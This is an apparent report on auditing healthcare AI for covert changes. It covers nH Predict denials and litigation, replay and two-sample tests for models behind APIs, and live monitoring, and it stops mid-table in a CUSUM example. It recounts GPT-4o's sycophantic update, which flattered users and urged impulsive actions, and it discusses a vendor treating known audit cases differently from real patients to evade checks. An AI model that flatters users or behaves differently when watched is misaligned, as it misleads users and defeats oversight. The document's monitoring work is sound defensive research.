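Suppose a coordinator checks on such a patient on day 16 and finds her still unsteady on the stairs. Approving another week would make the stay almost 40% longer than forecast. A coordinator without a target might approve it anyway, but one whose manager tracks how far stays run past the forecast has a reason to refer the case to a medical director, who may end coverage. nH Predict gives the same forecast in both cases, but the target has changed the objective of the review because staff now treat a planning estimate as a deadline.

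A hospital or regulator that ran the same patients through nH Predict before and after the target took effect would therefore get identical results. To find the change, it would need the managers' instructions and staff evaluations, or a record of forecasts and actual stays. If the target worked, more stays should end on or near the forecast day than before. The patient with the 16.6-day forecast received a coverage denial on day 17, according to the patient's attorney, but a single match proves little because an accurate forecast would often match the stay even without the target.

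The target could also eventually change the model. If naviHealth retrained nH Predict on stays that its own staff had cut short, the model would probably forecast shorter stays. There is no public evidence that this has happened.

Whether the target was covert depends on the buyer. UnitedHealth Group owns both naviHealth, the vendor, and UnitedHealthcare, one of its buyers. naviHealth also works for other insurers, including Humana since 2017, and it is unclear whether those insurers knew of the target.

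### Did nH Predict raise denials?

Senate investigators found that UnitedHealthcare's denials of post-acute care, meaning care in a facility after a hospital stay, rose sharply while its overall denial rate barely changed.

| UnitedHealthcare's prior authorization denial rate | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All services | 7.3% | 7.6% |
| All post-acute facilities | 8.7% | 22.7% |
| Skilled nursing facilities | 1.4% | 12.6% |

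The timing of the rise suggests that naviHealth contributed, but it cannot show whether nH Predict was responsible, because UnitedHealthcare was also introducing other tools in 2021, including the auto authorization model. UnitedHealth says that naviHealth began some of this work for it in July 2019, while the Senate investigators date the main transfer to 2021 and call 2022 the first full year. Most of the rise came after 2020, which fits the later date better.

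The figures also count requests for admission, whereas the target STAT reported concerned how long patients stayed once admitted. UnitedHealth said in sworn statements that until May 2023 staff ran an nH Predict report whenever they referred a request for admission to skilled nursing to a medical director. Notes in a January 2022 presentation described coordinators using the tool "to determine optimal" placement, but UnitedHealthcare told the investigators that the document was wrong if it implied that nH Predict decided admissions.

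The denial rate did not fall after naviHealth stopped running those reports, as it should have if they had been driving the denials. In a July 2026 letter to UnitedHealthcare, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) put the company's denial rate for skilled nursing at 12.9% in June 2024, slightly above the 2022 rate. This compares a single month with a full year, and reviewers may have kept the habits they formed while they had the reports, as doctors apparently did after Practice Fusion removed its alert. The comparison is still evidence against nH Predict as the direct cause.

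The June 2024 figures come from two reports by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services, covering 19 Medicare Advantage organizations. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) found that naviHealth processed half of all requests for skilled nursing and denied 14% of them. Insurers denied 11% of the requests they processed themselves, and other contractors denied 9%. Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports that naviHealth's denial rates were much higher for two more intensive kinds of facility.

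| Facility | naviHealth's denial rate, June 2024 | UnitedHealth's account of nH Predict's use |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 14% | Used during stays, but not for admissions since May 2023 |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 68% | Not used |
| Long-term acute care hospital | 73% | Not used |

If UnitedHealth's sworn statements are accurate, nH Predict cannot be responsible for the two highest rates. The Senate investigators found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rates rose between 2019 and 2022 for every type of post-acute facility, including those where the company says it does not use the tool. Something else must have contributed, such as a stricter reading of the medical criteria, other software or pressure on reviewers. naviHealth's methods may still deserve scrutiny, but the evidence does not show that nH Predict, its best-known algorithm, caused all of these denials.

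Appeals are an imperfect guide to how many denials were wrong. Across the 19 organizations, insurers denied 12% of requests for skilled nursing, patients and their doctors appealed 18% of those denials, and insurers reversed 95% of the denials they reconsidered. For denials that naviHealth had issued, the reversal rate on appeal was 97%. Overall, for every 1,000 requests, there were 120 denials, about 22 appeals and about 21 reversals. Nobody reconsidered the other 98 or so denials, and the 95% rate may not apply to them because people may have appealed the strongest cases.

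KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) suggests another reason for the high rate of reversals on appeal. An insurer that upholds its own denial must send the case to an independent reviewer, and losing there lowers the plan's quality rating. Insurers may therefore reverse denials for the few patients who appeal, even when they think the denial was defensible. AHIP, the insurers' trade association, said that the inspector general had overlooked missing paperwork and other administrative reasons for denials. The Better Medicare Alliance told Fierce Healthcare that the reports' data predated insurers' commitments to reduce prior authorization.

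Insurers reversed 43% of appealed denials for inpatient rehabilitation and 36% for long-term acute care, according to HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*. TechTarget reported that the inspector general's office cautioned that very high or low denial rates may reflect differences in how insurers apply coverage criteria, and that it plans to examine individual case files. Those files could show whether reviewers had good medical reasons, but might not reveal whether a manager's target had led someone to refer the case.

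The July 2026 letter, from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, asked UnitedHealthcare for more relevant figures: how many notices ending coverage it issued to patients in skilled nursing facilities, how long those patients had stayed, and how many appealed successfully. Combined with nH Predict's forecasts, these figures would allow a direct test of STAT's report. The senators also warned that misuse of predictive tools would probably spread as health care adopts more AI. They cited a January 2026 paper in *Health Affairs* by Michelle Mello and colleagues, *The AI Arms Race in Health Insurance Utilization Review*.

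### The lawsuit over nH Predict

Patients and the families of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023 (*Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*). In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith continue. The remaining claims concern the company's promise in its insurance documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions. The plaintiffs allege that nH Predict made them instead.

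The plaintiffs then asked for internal records, and UnitedHealth objected to many of the requests. On March 9, 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota granted some and refused others (*Order*, 2026).

| Subject | The court ordered UnitedHealth to produce | The court refused |
|---|---|---|
| nH Predict | Records of how it works, its development goals and expected benefits, and the names of its developers | Its data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines |
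| Staff | Performance, pay and disciplinary records for post-acute care coordinators and medical directors | Disciplinary records for all naviHealth employees |
| Oversight | The internal AI Review Board's records on nH Predict and its members' names | Internal investigations of other algorithms |
| Money | Records about buying naviHealth to handle post-acute claims, and projected savings on those claims | General figures for revenue and profit |

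The court called coordinators' performance measures directly relevant, rejecting UnitedHealth's argument that they were irrelevant because coordinators cannot deny care. These measures could matter because a step that never denies anything can still determine how many cases reach someone who does, as with EviCore's dial.

The court also rejected UnitedHealth's attempt to withhold everything from before July 2019, when it says it began using nH Predict. The judge wanted the plaintiffs to be able to compare training, incentives and denials before and after that date. But she accepted the company's sworn statement that it does not use the tool in inpatient rehabilitation or long-term acute care, because the plaintiffs had offered no evidence against it. She therefore refused requests for policies at those facilities.

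Without the data, rules or code, the plaintiffs cannot run nH Predict or check whether naviHealth altered its forecasts, but they may not need to. If managers changed the objective through staff targets, the instructions and evaluations are better evidence than the code. Development goals and projected savings may also show what the company wanted from the tool, which its outputs cannot establish. However, the plaintiffs got access to these records only after more than two years of litigation, and a hospital with doubts about a vendor has no comparable power to demand them.

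The case is still unresolved in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota. In May 2026, the court's *Order Granting Defendants’ Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026) gave UnitedHealth more time to hand over the records. Later that month, its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) postponed the deadlines for gathering evidence and for asking to proceed as a class action. By August, the parties were disputing whether UnitedHealth could add a defense based on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally prevents courts from second-guessing prices filed with a regulator. In *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the plaintiffs objected that UnitedHealth had known for months that they wanted to recover part of their premiums.

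In September 2026, social media posts presented the lawsuit as breaking news about an AI with a "90% error rate". *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) corrected them. Even if 90% of appealed denials were reversed, that would not be nH Predict's error rate, because an appeal reconsiders the denial of coverage, not the accuracy of the forecast.

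## Re-running a fixed set of cases to detect a changed model

The patients suing UnitedHealth cannot run nH Predict themselves, but a hospital that has bought a triage model or an AI scribe can usually run its system, since it already sends in patient data and reads the outputs all day. The hospital has black-box access, meaning it sees the inputs and outputs but not the model's weights, prompt or training data.

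A hospital with only black-box access can run a simple check called a replay test. It repeatedly runs a fixed collection of cases, the audit set, through the system and compares each new batch of outputs with the stored ones.

A bad flu season will shift a triage model's recommendations in the emergency department, but it should not shift them for an audit set of 600 stored cases, because those patients never change. A change in the patient population therefore cannot explain a difference between two runs of the set. Someone has changed the system, though that could be the vendor, the vendor's supplier or the hospital's own IT department.

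### Running the test

A replay test of a triage model has four steps:

1. The hospital chooses cases, many of them close to a threshold.
2. When it accepts the system from the vendor, it runs every case and stores the complete input and output, with the date and version number.
3. It runs the cases again on a schedule, perhaps monthly, and after every update the vendor announces.
4. It counts the cases that flipped, meaning that they crossed a threshold, and counts each direction separately.

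Small changes show up first in cases near a threshold. If a vendor raised a sepsis alert's threshold from 9 to 12, the results would change only for patients who score between 9 and 12. Patients with scores of 2 or 60 would get the same result as before.

The set also needs cases whose scores are far from any threshold, because retraining can change any score. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) compared six pairs of older and newer language model versions. The old version's low confidence did not fully explain which of its correct answers the new version got wrong.

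Storing the complete output helps to locate a change. A hospital that stored only scores would miss a moved threshold like EviCore's. If it also stored the alerts, it would find different alerts with identical scores, and could conclude that someone had changed the threshold or a rule applied after the model. Different scores would suggest a change in the model or in how the software prepares the model's inputs.

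Software that calculates age from a date of birth will treat a stored patient as a year older after twelve months. This can change the output even if the model has not changed, so the hospital has to shift the dates in each case before every run.

### How many cases the test needs

Many prediction models are deterministic: the same input always gives the same output. If such a model gives a different output on even one re-run case, that proves something changed. The hospital therefore needs only enough cases to make it likely that a change would alter the output for at least one of them.

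Suppose a change affects a share p of cases, and the hospital picks n cases at random. The chance that the change misses any one case is 1 − p, and the chance that it misses all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one flip, that second figure must be no higher than 0.05, which gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

| Share of cases the change affects | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
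| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Choosing cases near the threshold reduces these numbers considerably. If a change affects 1% of all patients, and all of them are among the 5% whose scores lie closest to the threshold, it affects one in five patients in that group, and 14 cases are enough. But such an audit set no longer resembles the hospital's patients. If 20% of the near-threshold cases flip, the hospital has to scale that figure down to work out how many real patients the change affects.

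### Which way the cases flipped

A shift toward throughput or billing should move outputs mostly in one direction, so the hospital also needs to know whether the flips lean one way. Suppose 30 cases flip and 24 of them move to a lower urgency. If the change had no tendency in either direction, each flip would be like a coin toss. A two-sided sign test calculates how often 30 tosses would give a split at least as uneven as 24 to 6, in either direction:

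p = 2 × [C(30,24) + C(30,25) + … + C(30,30)] / 2³⁰ ≈ 0.0014,

where C(30,24) is the number of ways to choose 24 cases from 30. Chance would produce such a split about once in 700 tries.

Detecting the direction of a change takes more cases than detecting the change itself. Five flips that all go the same way give a p of 0.0625, so the test needs at least six flips to get below the usual limit of 0.05. A change that affects 1% of cases would flip about three in a random set of 299, so the hospital would probably detect the change but not its direction.

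The comparison with a coin also assumes that cases were as likely to move up as down. If the audit set contained twice as many patients just above the threshold as just below it, a change that favored neither direction would send about 20 of 30 flips downward. It would send 24 or more downward about 8% of the time, so that result would be weak grounds for an accusation. The simplest solution is to choose equal numbers of patients on each side of the threshold.

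A shift in one direction may also be an improvement, if the old version rated too many patients as urgent. The hospital can check this if it knows what later happened to the patients in its audit set. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines a negative flip as a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong, and the negative flip rate as the share of all cases that are negative flips. If 18 of the 24 patients who moved down had needed intensive care, in a set of 600, the rate would be at least 3%. The hospital would then have good evidence that the change had made triage worse for very sick patients. To find the reason for the change, it would need other tests, such as altering one commercial fact in a case.

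### A heart scan tool that began to give lower scores

Radiologists at University Hospitals Cleveland Medical Center presented a comparison of this kind at a conference in 2025. Their hospital uses a commercial tool that measures calcium in the heart's arteries on chest scans taken to screen for lung cancer. A higher score means more calcium and a higher risk of heart disease.

The vendor had replaced version 1.3 of the tool with version 1.4 under a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The FDA authorizes these plans in advance so that manufacturers can make the listed changes without a new submission. The vendor promoted the update as an improvement, particularly in detecting stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open.

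The team ran both versions on the same 110 scans. As Carey reports in *Opportunistic screening leads to AI performance discovery*, version 1.4 found eight of the ten known stents and version 1.3 found none, so the advertised improvement was real. But in patients without stents, the average calcium score fell 36%, from 452.7 to 288.5. Eighteen patients moved from moderate to minimal risk and one moved from severe to minimal, while Carey lists none who moved up.

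Metal and calcium both look bright on these scans, so a model that had learned to stop counting stents might also have stopped counting some real calcium. Nobody alleges a hidden motive, but a vendor would produce the same pattern by quietly retuning the tool to reduce follow-up appointments. A replay test with a sign test would have flagged the change just as strongly in either case.

The evidence that the new scores are wrong is weaker than the evidence that they are lower. The radiologists favored version 1.3 in 64 of the 110 cases (58.2%) and disagreed with both versions in six, according to Carey's preview of the talk, *Postdeployment monitoring needed for AI software updates*. In the other 40 cases, they either favored the new version or had no preference. A calcium measurement from a dedicated heart scan would be a better test of whether the new scores are wrong than a preference between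 two outputs.

The hospital decided not to rely on the new version, but reverting to the previous one was not automatic, and the team was still discussing the next step with the vendor when it presented the results. Hospitals would benefit from a contractual right to the previous version, so that they can act on what a replay test finds.

### How many flips ordinary retraining causes

Even careful retraining changes some predictions, so a hospital needs to know how many changes to expect from a legitimate update. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, simulated retraining with records from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes. Their model predicted which weeks would bring more than three episodes of severe high blood sugar. They split each of four datasets into six batches by date, retrained the model as new batches arrived,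 and tested successive versions on a fixed group of patients kept out of the training data.

Between 0% and 7% of predictions flipped from one version to the next. At 7%, a retraining that left the objective unchanged would flip 42 cases in an audit set of 600. The number of flips after an announced retraining is therefore poor evidence of a changed objective, and the hospital should look at their direction instead. A deterministic model should produce no flips between announced updates, so even one is reason to call the vendor.

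Some groups of patients had more flips than others. Bilionis and colleagues called a patient's predictions unstable if more than 20% of them flipped or if repeated training runs disagreed too often. By the first measure, predictions were unstable for 5.4% of patients from lower-income households and 3.6% of those from higher-income ones. The figures were 4.2% for older children and 1.3% for younger ones. These differences did not always show up in the models' overall accuracy, the figure a vendor is most likely to report. An update that flips more predictions for poorer patients is a real problem, but ordinary retraining can cause it.

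The study is a limited guide to commercial products. Each dataset had between 99 and 181 patients, so the differences between groups are uncertain. The models were also weak. Even the best retraining method ranked a high-risk week above a low-risk one only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A more accurate model might have fewer borderline cases to flip. Bilionis and colleagues' flip rate also counts flips in both directions together, so it does not show how often honest retraining produces a lopsided result like 24 to 6.

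Vendors could fill this gap by publishing flip counts for their own updates, but at present few updates are officially reported. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that less than 2% of FDA-approved AI devices had a reported update that involved retraining on new data.

### Comparing notes that differ every time

An AI scribe rarely writes the same note twice from the same recording. A language model gives every possible next word a probability and then draws one at random using those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely word. Even at a temperature of zero, where the model should always choose the most likely word, answers can vary because the provider's computers process different customers' requests together. A hospital that checked each month for any difference between old and new notes would therefore find one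 every time, even if the model had not changed.

The solution is to collect several outputs for each case at acceptance and again later, then compare the two groups with a two-sample test. Suppose a hospital ran one recorded consultation through its scribe ten times at acceptance, and two of the ten notes mentioned the patient's mild kidney disease. A year later it runs the recording ten more times, and nine notes mention it. To see whether chance could explain the difference, the hospital repeatedly shuffles all 20 notes and splits them into two groups of ten. The shuffled groups would differ by at least as much as the real ones in about 1 shuffle in 180.

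Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, brought this approach to language models that companies rent out over the internet. They wanted a test that would work on whole passages of text without anyone having to decide in advance what to look for. Their measure of the distance between two groups of outputs is

MMD = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)].

In this formula, a and a′ are outputs from the first group, b and b′ are outputs from the second, E is an average, and k measures how similar two texts are. For k, Gao and colleagues counted the positions at which two texts had the same word or word fragment. If the model has not changed, old outputs are as similar to new ones as they are to other old ones, and the distance is close to zero. If it has changed, the last term shrinks and the distance grows. Shuffling the outputs, as in the kidney example, shows how large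 a distance chance alone would produce.

With 25 prompts, an average of ten outputs for each, and the false alarm rate set at 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it caught a typical change about three times in four. The changes included storing the model's numbers less precisely to save money and adding a hidden statistical mark to its text. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 each, and found that 11 gave outputs that differed from those of the version Meta had released.

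They also trained a model further on computer code and tested it on passages from Wikipedia. After only 42 training steps, the test detected the change more than half the time, even though the passages were unrelated to code. This is encouraging for hospitals, because retraining a scribe on cardiology notes might also detectably change its dermatology notes. But a new line in a prompt can have much narrower effects. An instruction about diabetic patients might not change any outputs on an audit set that has no diabetic patients.

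The choice of k determines what the test can find. A k that matches words will pick up a harmless change of style, such as "the patient denies chest pain" becoming "no chest pain". A hospital could instead compare only the diagnoses in each note, or the recommended time until the patient's next visit. Gao and colleagues warn that such coarse measures can miss other changes, so it makes sense to run a general test first and a specific one if the general test flags a change.

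### Detecting a changed model behind an interface

Most later tests are for software developers who use a language model through an API, an interface that lets their programs send requests to another company's model. They want to know whether the model has changed since last month, or whether a reseller has swapped it for a cheaper one.

The cheapest of these tests needs information that most services withhold. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent models the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities they gave to the first word or word fragment of the answer. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, but their average is steady enough to reveal a single step of further training. Only 23% of the services the team could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models, returned the probabilities.

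*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a substitute that needs only the text. It uses border inputs, which are prompts on which the model is almost exactly undecided between two first words. At a temperature near zero, a model normally gives the same first word every time, even after a slight change to the model. On a border input it alternates between two words, and a slight change can make one of them disappear. Border inputs correspond to cases near a threshold in a triage model. The researchers found them for most services, but could not find any for about one in five.

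*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to describing a standard replay test. The system sends the same prompts every few hours and adds up the evidence across runs, so it can detect changes too small to see in one comparison. In trials, it detected a new model, a new version, new serving software and lower numerical precision on the next run. It needed 18 runs to detect a drop in sampling temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, which would take a year and a half at a hospital that tested monthly.

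Two other methods check whether a service is running the model it claims to offer. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, asked models to pick a letter, number or color, because models differ in which ones they pick most often. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, counts answers that the claimed model would have been very unlikely to write. It requires a copy of that model, so it can't be used for models whose makers keep the weights private.

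| Test | Requests per check | Cost | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 250 | Under $1 per check | Catches 77.4% of changes (median), with 5% false alarms |
| Chauvin and colleagues (word probabilities) | 1, every hour | $0.14 a year | Ranks a changed model above an unchanged one 92% of the time |
| Chauvin and colleagues (border inputs) | 15, every hour | $2.20 a year | Ranks a changed model above an unchanged one 90% of the time |
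| Leshin and colleagues | 800 | Not reported | Caught four of five kinds of change on the next run |
| Miao and colleagues | 250 | $0.003 to $0.048 per check | Correct more than 99.5% of the time for four models |
| *API-TAIL* | 200 | Under $0.16 per check, plus computing | At most 6.9% false alarms; catches a swap of 10% of answers at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings |

The accuracy figures are hard to compare, because replacing a whole model is much easier to detect than one step of further training. They also depend on what counts as a false alarm. Honest providers choose different temperatures and add their own standing instructions, and *API-TAIL* is designed to ignore such differences. Its developers also required older tests to ignore them. Under that requirement, the tests from Gao and colleagues and from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu,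 Ye and colleagues, 2025) caught none of the swaps that affected 10% of answers. *API-TAIL* itself failed in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model.

A hospital would want the alarms that Miao and colleagues regard as a nuisance, which sound when the settings have changed but the model has not. A new standing instruction is one of the easiest ways to make a scribe favor billing, so a test that treats it as harmless variation is the wrong one to buy.

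These tests found frequent changes in real services, but few were explained. Chauvin and colleagues' test of word probabilities flagged 37 suspected changes across 189 services in a little over four months. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details. With border inputs, they found lasting changes at 8 of 53 services in 23 days. One of these changes matched a provider's public notice that it had redirected users to a different model. An alarm from Leshin and colleagues' system turned out to be caused by a switch of hardware supplier after a machine failed. None of the tests can show whether a change was caused by a broken machine or a new sales goal.

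A hospital also cannot apply most of these methods directly to an AI scribe, because it can only send a recording and get back a note. It cannot set the temperature, ask for a random number or read word probabilities. If the vendor named the underlying language model, the hospital could test it separately, but that test would bypass the vendor's prompt. Gao and colleagues' method is the easiest to adapt because it needs only ordinary outputs. With 25 recorded consultations run ten times each, the hospital would compare 250 new notes with 250 stored ones. The cost would depend mainly on what the vendor charges per consultation.

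### An update that passed OpenAI's own tests

OpenAI's experience in April 2025 is a reason for hospitals to be cautious about relying on a vendor's tests, even though a vendor can test its model far more thoroughly than any customer. That month, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them toward impulsive actions.

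According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the mixture used in training. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

The update passed OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before launch and decided to go ahead. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had noticed a problem and changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

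The trial with users was a poor safeguard because it partly measured what the new reward had trained the model to produce. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A scribe vendor could make the same mistake by rewarding its model for notes that doctors sign without editing and citing a low rate of edits as proof of quality. Doctors might leave a note alone because it is accurate, or because it supports a higher bill and contains nothing they would call false.

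OpenAI did not intend to make its model sycophantic, so this was not a covert change of objective. But the company did change what it rewarded, and it did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. A customer with a two-sample test would probably have noticed different answers, as after almost any update. To recognize the sycophancy, the customer would have needed suitable cases, such as a message from a patient who feels fine and has decided to stop taking a blood thinner, and could then have counted how many replies object. An audit set should therefore include situations in which the convenient answer and the right answer differ, even if the vendor has never mentioned them.

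### Keeping the audit set valid

An audit set becomes less useful as medicine changes. Cases from 2026 will include no patients on drugs that reach the market in 2028, and a hospital may replace the scanners that produced its stored images. A change in the system can also make the set less sensitive to later changes. If a vendor moves a threshold from 9 to 12, the cases that scored 9 are no longer close to it. Border inputs have the same weakness, as Leshin and colleagues point out, and may need replacing after every change.

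The hospital can add new cases every few months and run them alongside the old ones for a while before retiring any. *KBF* (2026) similarly generates new questions for language models, about facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, where even its wrong answers are consistent. A new case can reveal only changes that happen after the hospital adds it, so some of the original cases should stay in the set for as long as they make medical sense, to catch gradual changes. Leshin and colleagues' system starts again from a new baseline after each detected change, which makes each change easy to date but doesn't track the total change since the start.

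The vendor may also recognize the cases, since it receives every one that the hospital sends. It could deliberately treat them differently from real patients, or it might include them in its training data by accident, which would make the model do better on the audit set than on real patients. Chauvin and colleagues, in their study of word probabilities, argue that special treatment would risk inconsistencies elsewhere and would damage a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. Those risks may deter a large company, but a hospital should not depend on that.

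The hospital can hold some cases in reserve so that the vendor has little opportunity to learn them. It can run each reserve case once at acceptance, to store an output for comparison, and only once more after that. It can also keep some cases entirely unseen. These have no stored output, so the hospital would compare the system's answers with what happened to the patients.

Reserve cases also help check whether the audit set still represents the hospital's patients. Suppose 300 familiar cases produce no flips, while 12 of 300 similar reserve cases flip in the same month. If the system treated both groups alike, a difference that large would occur by chance less than once in 2,000 tries. The hospital would have good reason to think the familiar cases were no longer representative, whether because the vendor had trained on them or was handling them separately.

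Another remedy is to mix the test cases into ordinary traffic. Zhu and colleagues designed their test to do this, sending each prompt only once and using prompts that resemble normal requests. A test that repeats the same unusual prompt many times is easier to notice. A hospital could spread its cases over several weeks and submit them in the same format as real patients' cases.

A fictional patient entered into a working hospital's live records system could be given a bed, a prescription or a bill. Staff would need to mark the case in a way that only the hospital can see, and have a way to remove it before anyone acts on it. Cases adapted from former patients need new names and dates to protect those patients' privacy. The contract should also permit such testing, so that the vendor cannot object to it later.

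The system the hospital tests may also differ from the one used in patient care. Hospitals often test software on a separate copy, which can run an older version or different settings for innocent reasons. Running the same cases through both copies will reveal a difference. For an AI scribe, the surest method is to play a recording into the same app that doctors use.

Even the live system may not treat every request alike. Chauvin and colleagues, in their work on border inputs, cite faults at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded answers from its Claude models and went undetected for weeks, though at their worst they affected 16% of requests to one model. If a change affects 1% of cases but the provider applies it to only a tenth of requests, the chance of seeing it in any one request falls to 0.1%, and the hospital needs 2,995 requests instead of 299 for the same chance of detecting it. *Real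 Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used Gao and colleagues' test on resold language models, warns that a pass does not certify that a service is faithful, because the test covers only the outputs it sampled. Monitoring the outputs for real patients can extend coverage, although their cases change from month to month.

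## Monitoring live outputs and separating drift from a vendor's change

Between replay tests, a hospital can monitor the system's outputs for real patients. Live monitoring covers every patient and can raise an alarm within days, but the outputs can also change for many reasons unrelated to the vendor.

### What a hospital can count without knowing the right answers

A hospital can count a system's outputs as soon as they appear, long before anyone knows which were right. Five daily measures are especially useful for a triage model or an alert.

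| Daily measure | A vendor's change that could move it | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of scores | Retraining on a different label | Sicker patients |
| Alert rate | A higher or lower threshold | Flu season |
| Share of patients at each urgency level | A new cutoff between two levels | A holiday weekend |
| Share of records with missing fields | An update that no longer reads a field | A new form that stores vital signs elsewhere |
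| Overrides by clinicians | Less cautious recommendations | New staff, or a target for agreeing with the tool |

If alerts fall by a third while the distribution of scores stays the same, a change in patients is an unlikely cause, because healthier patients would have lowered the scores too. As in a replay test, this pattern points to a change in the threshold or a later rule. If scores and alerts fall together, the cause could be new patients or a new model, and the live figures are not enough to tell which.

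Some models replace a missing value with a typical one, so a form that records blood pressure in a new place could make sick patients look healthier to those models.

Overrides show how often clinicians and the system disagree, and in which direction. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), the Royal College of Radiologists' guidance for hospitals in Britain's National Health Service, gives an example involving collapsed lungs. If disagreement between the AI and radiologists rose from 3% to 8% over two consecutive audits, the department could review the affected cases and monitor the tool more closely until it understood why. A fall in overrides is harder to interpret, because the recommendations may have improved or staff may have stopped checking them.

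AI scribes have no score or alert rate to monitor. IHI, a nonprofit that works on health care quality, says that standard metrics "do not translate cleanly" to generative tools and that early approaches include structured review by clinicians. A hospital can still track note length, empty sections, the amount of editing and billing codes.

### What hospitals learn only later

The hospital needs to know what happened to patients to judge whether a system has become better or worse, because counting outputs does not show this. With those outcomes, it can check calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match actual frequencies. If the system is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk of dying will die. The hospital can also count missed cases, such as patients who developed sepsis without setting off an alert.

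Nobody can check a forecast of 30-day survival until 30 days have passed, and some cancers take years to appear. Feng and colleagues suggest also checking how well the model predicts an earlier outcome, such as five-day survival. The earlier outcome would be a poor substitute for the real one in a clinical trial, but it is good enough for an early warning because a false alarm leads only to an investigation.

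Rare outcomes cause a further delay. Suppose a hospital admits 100 patients a day and 2.9% of them have sepsis, the proportion in Dutta and colleagues' study. That is about 87 cases a month. If the alert went from catching 80% of cases to 70%, missed cases would rise from about 17 a month to 26. Chance alone moves the monthly number by about four in either direction, so a single month's count would strongly suggest a decline but not confirm it.

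Treatment also distorts the outcomes, a problem known as confounding by treatment. In an example from Feng and colleagues, an alert warns of dangerously low blood pressure, staff respond with fluids or drugs, and the patient's blood pressure stays up. The alert then looks like a false alarm in the record, although it may have been right.

Suppose 100 patients set off this alert, and 40 of them would have had an episode without treatment. If staff prevent 30 of those episodes, only 10% of the alerts will appear correct, compared with 40% if nobody had acted on them. The model is the same in both cases, but the share of its alerts that appear correct falls as staff prevent more episodes.

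The most reliable solution is to withhold the predictions for a random sample of patients, but a hospital may find that hard to justify ethically. Statistical adjustment is another option, but it depends on strong assumptions that must hold for as long as monitoring continues. Looking only at untreated patients doesn't solve the problem either, because the model rated most of them as low risk.

### A cumulative sum chart

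Daily figures vary by chance, so a hospital needs a rule for deciding when a movement deserves attention. Control charts, which manufacturers developed to monitor production, provide one. They plot a measure over time and raise an alarm when it crosses a limit. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, is good at finding small but lasting changes because it adds up each day's departure from normal:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − m − k), with an alarm when S(t) reaches h.

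Suppose an emergency department sees 100 patients a day, and its triage tool normally rates 20% of them urgent. On day 6 the vendor retunes the tool, and the average falls to 16%. The formula adds up increases, so to detect this fall the hospital charts the share of patients who are not urgent, which rises from 80% to 84%. The symbols have these meanings:

- t is the day.
- x(t) is the percentage of patients on day t whom the tool does not rate urgent.
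- m is the normal value of x, here 80.
- k is the allowance, a daily excess that the hospital ignores. The usual choice is half the change it wants to detect, here 2 points.
- S(t) is the running total after day t. It starts at 0, and the "max" stops it from going below 0, so a run of unusually urgent days cannot build up credit that would hide a later change.
- h is the alarm limit, here 16.

| Day | Rated urgent | x(t) | x(t) − m − k | S(t) |
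|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 79 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 17% | 83 | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 22% | 78 | −4 | 0 |
| 4 | 18% | 82 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 20% | 80 | −2 | 0 |
| 6 (tool retuned) | 15% | 85 | +3 | 3 |
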